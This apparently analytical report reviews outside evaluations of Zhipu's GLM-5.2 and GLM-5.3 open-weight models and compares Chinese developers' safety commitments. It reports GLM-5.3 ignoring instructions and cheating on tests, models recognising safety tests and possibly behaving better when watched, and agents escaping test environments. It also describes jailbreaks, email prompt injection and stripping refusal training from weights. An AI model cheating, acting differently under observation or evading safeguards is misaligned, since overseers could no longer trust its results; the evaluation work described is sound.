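CAISI, the US government testing body, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, about three weeks after the model came out. It ran the model on its own servers with Zhipu's recommended settings, and checked its set-up by reproducing two of Zhipu's published scores. In the capability tests, it used versions of the American models without their outer layer of safeguards, to reduce the number of refusals that would lower their scores.

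| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: building attacks on a browser engine | 21.4% | 38.1% | 40.7% | 57.2% |
| CTF-Archive: difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3% | 48.4% | 70.5% | 65.6% |
| PortBench: rewriting programs in another language | 41.7% | 60.7% | 78.0% | 80.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified: repairing software | 75.3% | 87.1% | 81.0% | 89.6% |
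| GPQA Diamond: science questions | 91.4% | 90.9% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

GLM-5.2 came close to the American models on science questions but was well behind on hacking and on PortBench, a private test that CAISI built. Zhipu had reported that the model's coding ability fell between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard benchmarks, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test of its own. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers can leak into training data. A private test avoids both problems, but outsiders can't check its questions.

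CAISI combined its results with item response theory, a statistical method that estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are. On CAISI's scale, a model 400 points ahead of another has ten times the odds of solving a task. If the weaker model solves half the tasks of a given difficulty, the stronger one should solve about 91% of them. By this measure, GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

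The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar result with its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2 and an open model from DeepSeek. AISI gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with little security experience to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level, although the hardest level had only eight tasks.

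AISI also tested whether the models could carry out a long attack without help. It used a simulated company network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path, which the institute estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. The institute couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had trouble sustaining a long plan.

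Together, these results put leading open models four to seven months behind closed ones, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI considers the seven-month figure less certain because it comes from only a few simulated networks. Those networks had no defenders, which made them easier to attack than a well-protected company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

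The gap in months measures how long an ability takes to reach the public as an open model. It is a poor measure of how much the best closed models have improved in the meantime. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which both made unusually large jumps in hacking ability, came out two months before GLM-5.2. AISI warned that its result was not a prediction of whether open models would soon make similar jumps.

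AISI estimated that one long run on the simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 at Zhipu's prices, compared with roughly $85 with either Claude model. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) put GLM-5.2's running costs at about half those of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A lower price lets attackers afford more attempts, but it also helps defenders with small budgets.

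Irregular found the same weakness on long attacks. Its *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model completed none of the multi-stage scenarios, although it often finished the reconnaissance or an early break-in. It also solved none of the open-ended research problems. So in mid-2026, GLM-5.2 could probably help a skilled attacker with parts of an attack, but there was little sign that it could carry out a whole attack alone.

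### When GLM-5.2 refused and when it helped

CAISI (2026), released on 17 July, called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security "mixed" in its summary. The model refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of the ten tasks that involved building an attack. Ten tasks are too few to estimate the refusal rate precisely, since a model that refuses 26% of such tasks would still refuse none of ten about one time in twenty. But they are enough to rule out that GLM-5.2 usually refuses this kind of work.

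CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on the malicious questions and used the most effective one for each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most questions. When it answered, the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed, so an attacker gained little.

GLM-5.2 did worse in biology, where it answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models in the comparison. CAISI graded whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct. A detailed answer with a serious mistake might be useless to someone trying to make a weapon, so the test shows that the safeguards were loose but not how much the model could actually help.

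GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks SaferAI set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on a TechCrunch report. Dual-use tasks have both legitimate and harmful purposes. SaferAI also placed the model only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 in these two fields.

The two sets of hacking results are compatible, because the only hacking requests that GLM-5.2 mostly refused were CAISI's 30 openly malicious questions. The biology results agree less well, because GLM-5.2 refused some of CAISI's questions. A different choice of questions could explain the difference.

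GLM-5.2's best result was in a test of agent hijacking. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, and a poorly protected AI agent that reads the email for a user will follow them. CAISI put such instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using 31 publicly known attacks, and none worked on GLM-5.2. CAISI then had a program search for new attacks, but tested only one malicious task. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open models but not for as long as the closed American ones.

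CAISI is an agency of a government that competes with China over AI, so readers might reasonably suspect bias. Its favourable findings on hijacking and jailbreaks are evidence that it wasn't simply trying to discredit the model, and the British institute's tests support CAISI's estimate of the model's hacking ability. In comparing safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with classifiers that screen requests where the developer had set them up, but ran GLM-5.2 without any filters that Zhipu may use on its own servers. This is the right test of what someone can do with the downloaded model, but it probably understates how much Zhipu's hosted service blocks.

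### GLM-5.3 and working attacks

CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 on 17 September 2026, three weeks after Zhipu released the weights, and called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Fasano and colleagues quote this description in their study for Anthropic. Japan's AI Safety Institute followed with its own assessment on 30 October. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 describes the institute's results in detail in *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

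Both institutes used ExploitBench, so their results can be compared with Zhipu's. The Japanese article gives the GLM-5.3 scores out of 16, and the table converts them to percentages.

| Tester | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| CAISI | 21.4% | about 61% |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | 21.0% | 52.1% |

All three testers found that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2. Some of the remaining difference between their scores comes from their methods. For GLM-5.3, CAISI, an American government agency, ran each task three times and kept the best result, while the Japanese institute generally ran it once. The model card for *GLM-5.3* describes combining the model's results across three revisions of each task. Zhipu evidently didn't exaggerate this score, and if anything CAISI rated the model higher than Zhipu did.

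The Japanese institute nearly published the opposite conclusion. In its first run, GLM-5.3 scored 3.8%, far below GLM-5.2. The records showed that in 32 of the 41 tasks, GLM-5.3 had never submitted anything to the scoring tool. After the institute changed three settings in the software that passes information between the model and the test, GLM-5.3's score rose to 52.1%, while GLM-5.2's rose from 17.5% to 21.0%. The institute couldn't say which of the changes had mattered.

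A tester who stopped after the first run would have reported that GLM-5.3 was almost harmless. A developer could make the same mistake in its own tests, which is one reason to want the method published along with the result. As the Japanese institute pointed out, anyone with the weights can keep changing the tools and instructions, so a low score under one set of conditions doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.

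The Japanese test also supplied a figure that Zhipu had left out. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, the last stage of an attack, on seven of the 41 flaws, while GLM-5.2 achieved it on none. The scoring tool ran the submitted code and checked what it did, so success required a working attack, not just a description of one. The 41 tasks took 74 hours in total and cost about $679 at standard prices.

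Several features of the test make the result less alarming than it sounds:

- The browser engine ran by itself. A real browser puts further barriers between the engine and the rest of the computer, and the model didn't have to break through them.
- All the flaws were already public. GLM-5.3 may have seen analyses of them, or even finished attacks, during training.
- CAISI's description of ExploitBench says the model also receives the patch that repairs the flaw, which shows it where to look.

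An attacker often has that last advantage too, because software makers publish their fixes and many users are slow to install them. ExploitBench resembles that situation fairly closely, but it is much weaker evidence of whether a model can find flaws that nobody knows about.

Anthropic's researchers found that GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *GLM-5.3*, an article on the blog of the web-hosting company Donweb. If both models had 410 attempts, their success rates were about 12% and 14%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, and less than five months later a model with roughly the same ability on this test was free to download. The gap that AISI had measured for weaker models therefore seems to have held for one of the jumps it had been unsure about.

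GLM-5.3 also did better on long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed ones. Counting a scenario as completed after one success is a lenient standard, but attackers can often retry.

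Irregular also reported that, in separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored its instructions. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), published on a security news site, reported that the model had cheated. Zhipu knew this could happen, and in its own run of ExploitBench it restricted the websites the model could reach to stop it from cheating.

Cheating makes the capability results harder to interpret, because a model that finds an answer somewhere it isn't allowed to look appears more skilled than it is. Cheating is also relevant to loss of control, as are the shortcuts GLM-5 took when it designed presentation slides.

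### How well GLM-5.3's safeguards held

In a study Anthropic published on 29 September 2026, Fasano and colleagues found that simple attacks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on.

Even at 64%, the lowest of those success rates, a model has little protection. If attempts were independent, an attacker would succeed within two attempts 87% of the time and within three 95% of the time. Attempts with the same request aren't fully independent, so the real figures may be lower.

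Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result because it sells closed models, and its argument for restricting Mythos is stronger if open rivals are unsafe. It also knows its own safeguards and had probably built them with simple attacks in mind, so a perfect score for Claude is less impressive than it would be from a neutral tester. Fasano and colleagues do acknowledge that defenders can benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities.

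The finding on ability has good independent support from the Japanese institute, which sells no models. The finding on safeguards has less support. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the 64% to 100% range, and Zhipu doesn't seem to have responded to it publicly. CAISI's and SaferAI's findings on GLM-5.2 make the result plausible. But Zhipu said it had strengthened GLM-5.3's safeguards during the two-week delay, so results for the earlier model can't settle the question. Zhipu could settle it by publishing refusal rates for the version it released.

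Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 in the 39 days since its release. According to the Donweb article, he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but that is a short time, and investigators often can't tell which tools an intruder used, especially when the model ran on the intruder's own machine. The Japanese institute mentions reports of attackers installing open-weight models on cloud servers they had broken into.

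### Why safeguards don't survive a download

Request filters and account bans stay on Zhipu's servers, so only the trained refusals come with a downloaded model. Zhipu trained the model to refuse by adjusting its weights, and anyone with a copy can adjust them again. This takes far less computing power than the original training because it only has to change how the model responds to certain requests and can leave its knowledge intact. AISI describes refusal training as often easy to reverse for someone with the weights.

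Zhipu also can't fix or recall the copies that people have already downloaded, so AISI calls the risk from releasing a dangerous open model persistent and irreversible. AISI still values open models for benefits such as privacy, lower cost and some kinds of safety research, and its researchers use them.

CAISI didn't test copies of GLM-5.2 with their refusals removed, and it describes its findings as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. If attackers can alter GLM-5.3, the ExploitBench scores are a better guide to the risk than any refusal rate.

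### Models that recognise a test

Refusal rates can also mislead because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, which covers work by the research group Neo Research, reports that Chinese models have begun to recognise tests. The problem extends beyond China. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus had the highest recognition rate, at nearly 80%, and OpenAI writes that such awareness has already affected some alignment test results.

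The caution applies mostly to good scores. A question that states a criminal purpose looks like a test, so GLM-5.2's refusals of CAISI's 30 malicious questions may overstate how often it would refuse a real criminal. A model that helps with an attack during a test can't be imitating safe behaviour, but it might have helped because it treated the task as a harmless exercise, so bad results are a little uncertain too. Hacking scores are less affected, because code that takes over a browser engine works whether or not the model treated the task as a test, though a model could in principle hold back its full ability.

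Clement Neo, a co-founder of Neo Research, told the South China Morning Post that Western developers such as Anthropic had invested heavily in research on this risk, while Chinese developers had focused on capability benchmarks. Zhipu's recent technical reports fit that description. A developer can study the problem more easily than outsiders, because it can track how the behaviour changes during training and compare test results with ordinary use of its service.

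### What outsiders measured and Zhipu didn't report

Under the Seoul commitments, signatories should assess both a model's abilities and its safeguards. The table compares the outside tests with what Zhipu published about GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

| Subject | Outside tests | Zhipu's own publications |
|---|---|---|
| Building attacks on known flaws | CAISI, Japan's institute, Anthropic | Scores, without a threshold |
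| Carrying out a long attack alone | AISI, Irregular | No results |
| Refusing to help with attacks | CAISI, SaferAI, Anthropic | A description of safeguards, without results |
| Refusing sensitive biology requests | CAISI, SaferAI | No results |
| Resisting hijacking by hidden instructions | CAISI | No results |
| Ignoring instructions or cheating | Irregular | No rates |

Zhipu published numbers on only one of the six subjects, and none before August 2026. CAISI noted that the company had published no results on hacking, hijacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, although Zhipu later published that model's hacking scores when comparing it with GLM-5.3.

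Biology is the clearest omission from the GLM reports. It is among the best-known severe risks and is unrelated to the coding market in which Zhipu competes, and two outside testers found that GLM-5.2's biology safeguards were loose or absent. Zhipu may have tested biology privately, but the fine-tuning tests it reported to the Future of Life Institute did not include it.

Outside tests can't fully replace the missing reports because they began after the weights were public, when a bad result could no longer change the decision to release. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 came 20 days after the weights, and the Japanese one came 63 days after. Zhipu could have given the model to one of these institutes during the two-week delay.

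## What Chinese developers outside the Seoul commitments published

Several Chinese developers never signed the Seoul commitments. If they published at least as much about frontier risk as Zhipu did, Zhipu's signature explains little about what it published. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot are useful comparisons because they compete directly with Zhipu. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, is another because it has written far more about severe risks than any of these companies.

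### Shanghai AI Laboratory's red and yellow lines

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI released a framework for managing frontier risk, which they hoped other developers would adopt, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The framework included a statement of which outcomes are intolerable, which Zhipu had promised in Seoul but hadn't published.

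A red line marks an unacceptable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model could contribute to one. In biology, for example, one red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework names two public benchmarks that developers can use as tests.

To place a model, evaluators work out how a harm could happen. They consider where people will use the model, who might cause the harm, and which of the model's abilities would make it possible. They then test those abilities and assign the model to a zone for each risk:

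- In the green zone, the developer can release the model in the ordinary way and keep monitoring it.
- In the yellow zone, it needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model.
- In the red zone, it should suspend development, release or both until it has reduced the risk.

This is close to what the Seoul signatories agreed to write, although the laboratory had made no such promise.

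### What the laboratory found

Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the method to 18 models and covered seven risks. None of the models reached a red zone.

| Risk | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All green |
| Uncontrolled AI research, in which a model hides its aims while helping to develop AI | All green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
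| Strategic deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Possibly yellow for most models |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone assigned |

This Chinese study of severe risks came 14 months after Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments. Eight of its 18 models were from DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed, and none were from Zhipu. The laboratory chose the models, so Zhipu's absence isn't evidence that it avoided testing.

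The next major update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), did include a Zhipu model, GLM-4.7. It contained new results on cyberattacks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, but didn't update the work on biological and chemical weapons.

For cyberattacks, they used 32 simulated environments. Seventeen had a single vulnerable server, seven had several computers, five required the model to move from one computer to another, and three had a firewall. The model had five attempts at each. The overall score gives these groups weights of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%, so GLM-4.7's result was:

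0.2 × 0.410 + 0.3 × 0.210 + 0.3 × 0.067 + 0.2 × 0 ≈ 0.17

GLM-4.7 came fifth out of ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 led with 0.335, and GPT-5.2 scored 0.280. No model completed the longest attack. Outside testers later found the same weakness in GLM-5.2.

Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, but their table lists three models with a score of one third on the firewall tasks. The inconsistency doesn't affect GLM-4.7, which scored zero on those tasks and would still be fifth if the other three models lost those points.

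In the persuasion tests, each model tried to change another language model's opinion. GLM-4.7 succeeded in 97.1% of conversations, the third-highest rate of the ten models. In a simulated vote it succeeded 83.6% of the time, in the middle of a range from 65.3% to 94.4%. These results are weak evidence of how well GLM-4.7 could manipulate people, because language models are easily persuaded, and Liu and colleagues describe a bias towards compliance.

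The chapters on cyberattacks and persuasion give GLM-4.7's scores but don't assign it to a zone, so readers can't tell which precautions the laboratory would have expected from Zhipu. Even so, a non-signatory published an assessment of a GLM model's severe risks in the same month that Zhipu listed a hacking benchmark among GLM-5's coding results.

### Zhipu's framework with Concordia AI

In November 2026, Zhipu put its name to a similar document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which adapts the Shanghai method to open-weight models. Five of the contributors work at Concordia AI and three at Zhipu. It uses the red and yellow lines from the second version of the Shanghai framework, published in July 2026.

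They mainly argue that a given ability is more dangerous in an open model because the developer can no longer control its use, so the threshold for concern should be lower. They also consider how well society can cope. A model might be too dangerous to release today but acceptable once defenders have fixed more of their software.

Tse and colleagues recommend testing both the version of a model that the developer plans to release and the versions a skilled attacker could make from it. They consider tests under malicious fine-tuning necessary before open release because, although most users can't remove a model's refusals, a professional team can do it once and share the altered copy with everyone else.

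They also recommend filtering dangerous material out of the pre-training data, because a user can't reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. This seems to be one of the most durable protections, though a user can still give the model the missing information.

In their version of the zones, a developer may publish the weights of a green model. A yellow model needs a staged or restricted release, such as one limited to approved researchers. The developer should suspend or postpone the release of a red model.

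This is Zhipu's fullest public discussion of severe risk, and it appeared 21 months after the Seoul deadline. It covers much of what Zhipu had promised, including thresholds, safeguards and conditions for stopping a release. But Tse and colleagues address their recommendations to developers in general. They don't commit Zhipu to following the recommendations, name anyone at the company who could stop a release, or place a GLM model in a zone.

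The thresholds would also be hard for an outsider to check. Tse and colleagues recommend a "holistic judgment" that combines the setting, the likely attackers, the model's abilities and society's resilience, without a separate test for each, so two careful evaluators could easily disagree about the result. Tse and colleagues also leave loss of control off their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. That omission is reasonable in a companion to the Shanghai framework, but it would be a serious gap if this were Zhipu's only framework.

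Tse and colleagues cite GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. They write that security partners evaluated the model before wider access, but DoNews had reported that coding subscribers could use it on launch day. Zhipu hasn't published the malicious fine-tuning tests that are necessary under the framework.

The main text of Zhipu's framework doesn't mention the Seoul commitments, and its red and yellow lines come from a laboratory that never signed the commitments. The pledge is therefore less likely to have been the main reason for the framework. Zhipu may instead have written it because of Concordia AI, which worked on both Zhipu's framework and the laboratory's. Concordia AI also held workshops on open-weight models in Paris and Shanghai in 2026, and Zhipu may have been more willing to write a framework with an experienced partner than alone.

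### DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot

DeepSeek's report on its flagship model, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), covers the model's design, training and performance, much like Zhipu's report on GLM-5. None of its headings concerns safety, red-teaming or dangerous capabilities. DeepSeek considered the model three to six months behind the leading models in reasoning and about level with GLM-5.1 on agent tasks. Zhipu has similarly capable models and, unlike DeepSeek, signed the Seoul commitments, but its GLM-5 report has no safety section either.

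DeepSeek had been more open about an earlier model, R1. Its paper on R1 went through peer review at *Nature*, which Tse and colleagues give as an example of good practice. They also cite its warning that better reasoning makes a jailbroken model more useful to someone with harmful aims.

Alibaba doesn't appear to have published a risk threshold or its own tests for dangerous capabilities in its Qwen models. The Shanghai results give some evidence of those models' risks but don't show what Alibaba tested before releasing them.

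The strongest evidence that signing the Seoul commitments had no special effect comes from Moonshot. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company announced it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a new model whose weights it planned to publish.

Three months earlier, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3. The model scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, well below the 76.2% average of the top American models, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. Moonshot was willing to limit its next model despite this gap.

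The table compares the five developers. The third column refers to a set of Chinese industry commitments from December 2024.

| Developer | Signed Seoul? | First signatory of the Chinese commitments? | Published on frontier risk | Release decision based on hacking risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | Yes | Yes | Hacking scores; joint framework in November 2026 | Delayed GLM-5.3's weights |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | No | No | Framework in 2025; test results in 2025 and 2026 | None found |
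| DeepSeek | No | Yes | No safety section in the V4 report | None found |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | No thresholds or test results found | None found |
| Moonshot | No | No | No thresholds found | Reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability |

Zhipu did more in 2026 than DeepSeek or Alibaba. But Shanghai AI Laboratory published thresholds and test results well before Zhipu's joint framework, and Moonshot, which had signed neither set of commitments, limited a model's abilities.

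### The Chinese commitments of December 2024

The China AI Industry Alliance announced its Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments with 17 companies, including Zhipu, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. MiniMax and 01.AI, which joined the Seoul commitments two months later, also signed. The companies made promises in six areas:

1. They would set up safety teams, decide on risk baselines and take suitable precautions with open-source projects.
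2. They would have experts try to make models fail before each release or update.
3. They would protect training data and users' information.
4. They would secure the hardware and software that run their models.
5. They would tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and risks.
6. They would research the safety of newer uses, such as AI agents and robots, and share their findings.

Much of this overlaps with the Seoul commitments. Singer found some identical language and thinks Seoul directly inspired the Chinese text.

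The biggest difference from the Seoul commitments is in thresholds. The Chinese signatories promised "realistic safety risk baselines", but they set no deadline for publishing them and didn't promise to withhold a model that exceeded one. They prioritized testing a model's general reasoning and its reliability in fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law, but a model could do well in all of these and still be able to build cyberattacks.

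The Chinese text gives more detail on data and infrastructure and directly addresses open-source projects. Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to support the economy. A later version came closer to addressing frontier risk. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* quotes its new promise to strengthen the assessment of misuse "in frontier fields" and to prevent misuse in high-risk situations.

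China's industry ministry guides the Alliance, and the Alliance's earlier work was a foundation for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. So a company might reasonably treat promises made through the Alliance as an early sign of future regulation.

Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba all signed these commitments in December 2024, so the commitments can't explain why Zhipu later behaved differently from the other two. They also can't explain Moonshot's decision, unless Moonshot joined later or felt pressure from the companies that had signed.

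### Other explanations for Zhipu's conduct

Zhipu attributed the GLM-5.3 delay to the model's hacking ability. Moonshot, which had signed nothing, also made its decision because of hacking risk, which supports Zhipu's explanation. If rising capability is the main cause, we would expect developers to restrict their most dangerous models and release weaker ones freely, whether or not they signed the Seoul commitments. Company records showing that Zhipu decided on the delay soon after it saw the test scores would be strong evidence for this. A decision made before the tests would point to another cause.

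Zhipu also had an American example to follow. Its trusted-access scheme resembled the one Anthropic had used since April. But Zhipu published GLM-5.2's weights in June without a comparable delay, so the example alone wasn't enough to make it hold a model back. Zhipu may have learned from it what to do once its own model became more dangerous. Internal plans that discussed Anthropic's scheme would support this, as would a pattern of Chinese developers copying American restrictions regardless of their own test results.

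*The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that in the weeks before GLM-5.3's launch, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers described AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems. By August, these accounts could also have made any developer more careful about releasing a model with strong hacking skills, or at least more eager to look careful.

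Pressure from the Chinese government is also plausible, since Popa reported that Beijing was already considering limits on open models in July. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought a change in regulation might be imminent.

Official guidance had also become more practical. According to Geopolitechs, the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, contains more than 30 measures for developers, providers and users, including ways to return to an earlier version of a model. Zhipu later told the Future of Life Institute that it could return to earlier versions. It may have been following the framework, but many companies keep earlier versions for ordinary engineering reasons.

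A third version followed on 14 September 2026, a month after GLM-5.3's launch. It couldn't have caused the delay unless Zhipu had seen a draft, but it could have influenced the November framework, in which Tse and colleagues cite it. An official request to Zhipu would be the best evidence of government influence. Similar changes at several companies soon after new guidance would also be evidence, and Moonshot's October announcement may be one such change.

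Zhipu's stock listing in January 2026 may have mattered because a serious misuse of its models could now hurt the share price and prompt questions from investors. But the GLM-5 report, published a month after the listing, had no safety section, so the listing had no obvious immediate effect. This explanation would be better supported if investors had asked about misuse before Zhipu changed its policy, or if listed developers became more open than unlisted ones with similar models.

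The best evidence that the Seoul pledge influenced Zhipu would be a draft framework from before the February 2025 deadline, or internal documents that gave the pledge as a reason for the GLM-5.3 delay. An increase in Zhipu's safety reporting soon after May 2024, without a similar increase at DeepSeek or Alibaba, would also have supported this, but safety reporting in Zhipu's technical reports decreased.

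### Why the comparison can't settle the cause

Companies that chose to sign the Seoul commitments, as Zhipu did, may already have been more concerned about severe risks than those that didn't. Zhang Peng had endorsed red lines for AI two months before the Seoul summit. The same concern could have led Zhipu both to sign and to delay GLM-5.3, even if the pledge had no effect.

The comparison also covers very few companies. If signing made no difference and each of the four commercial developers in the table were equally likely to be the most open about frontier risk, Zhipu would still have a 25% chance of ranking first. Even a clear lead for Zhipu would therefore be weak evidence that the pledge worked. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the pledge too late to add much evidence.

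If Singer is right that the Seoul pledge inspired the Chinese commitments, it could also have changed how DeepSeek and Alibaba approached safety, even though neither signed it. Comparing them with Zhipu would then underestimate the pledge's total effect, because it would have influenced both sides of the comparison.
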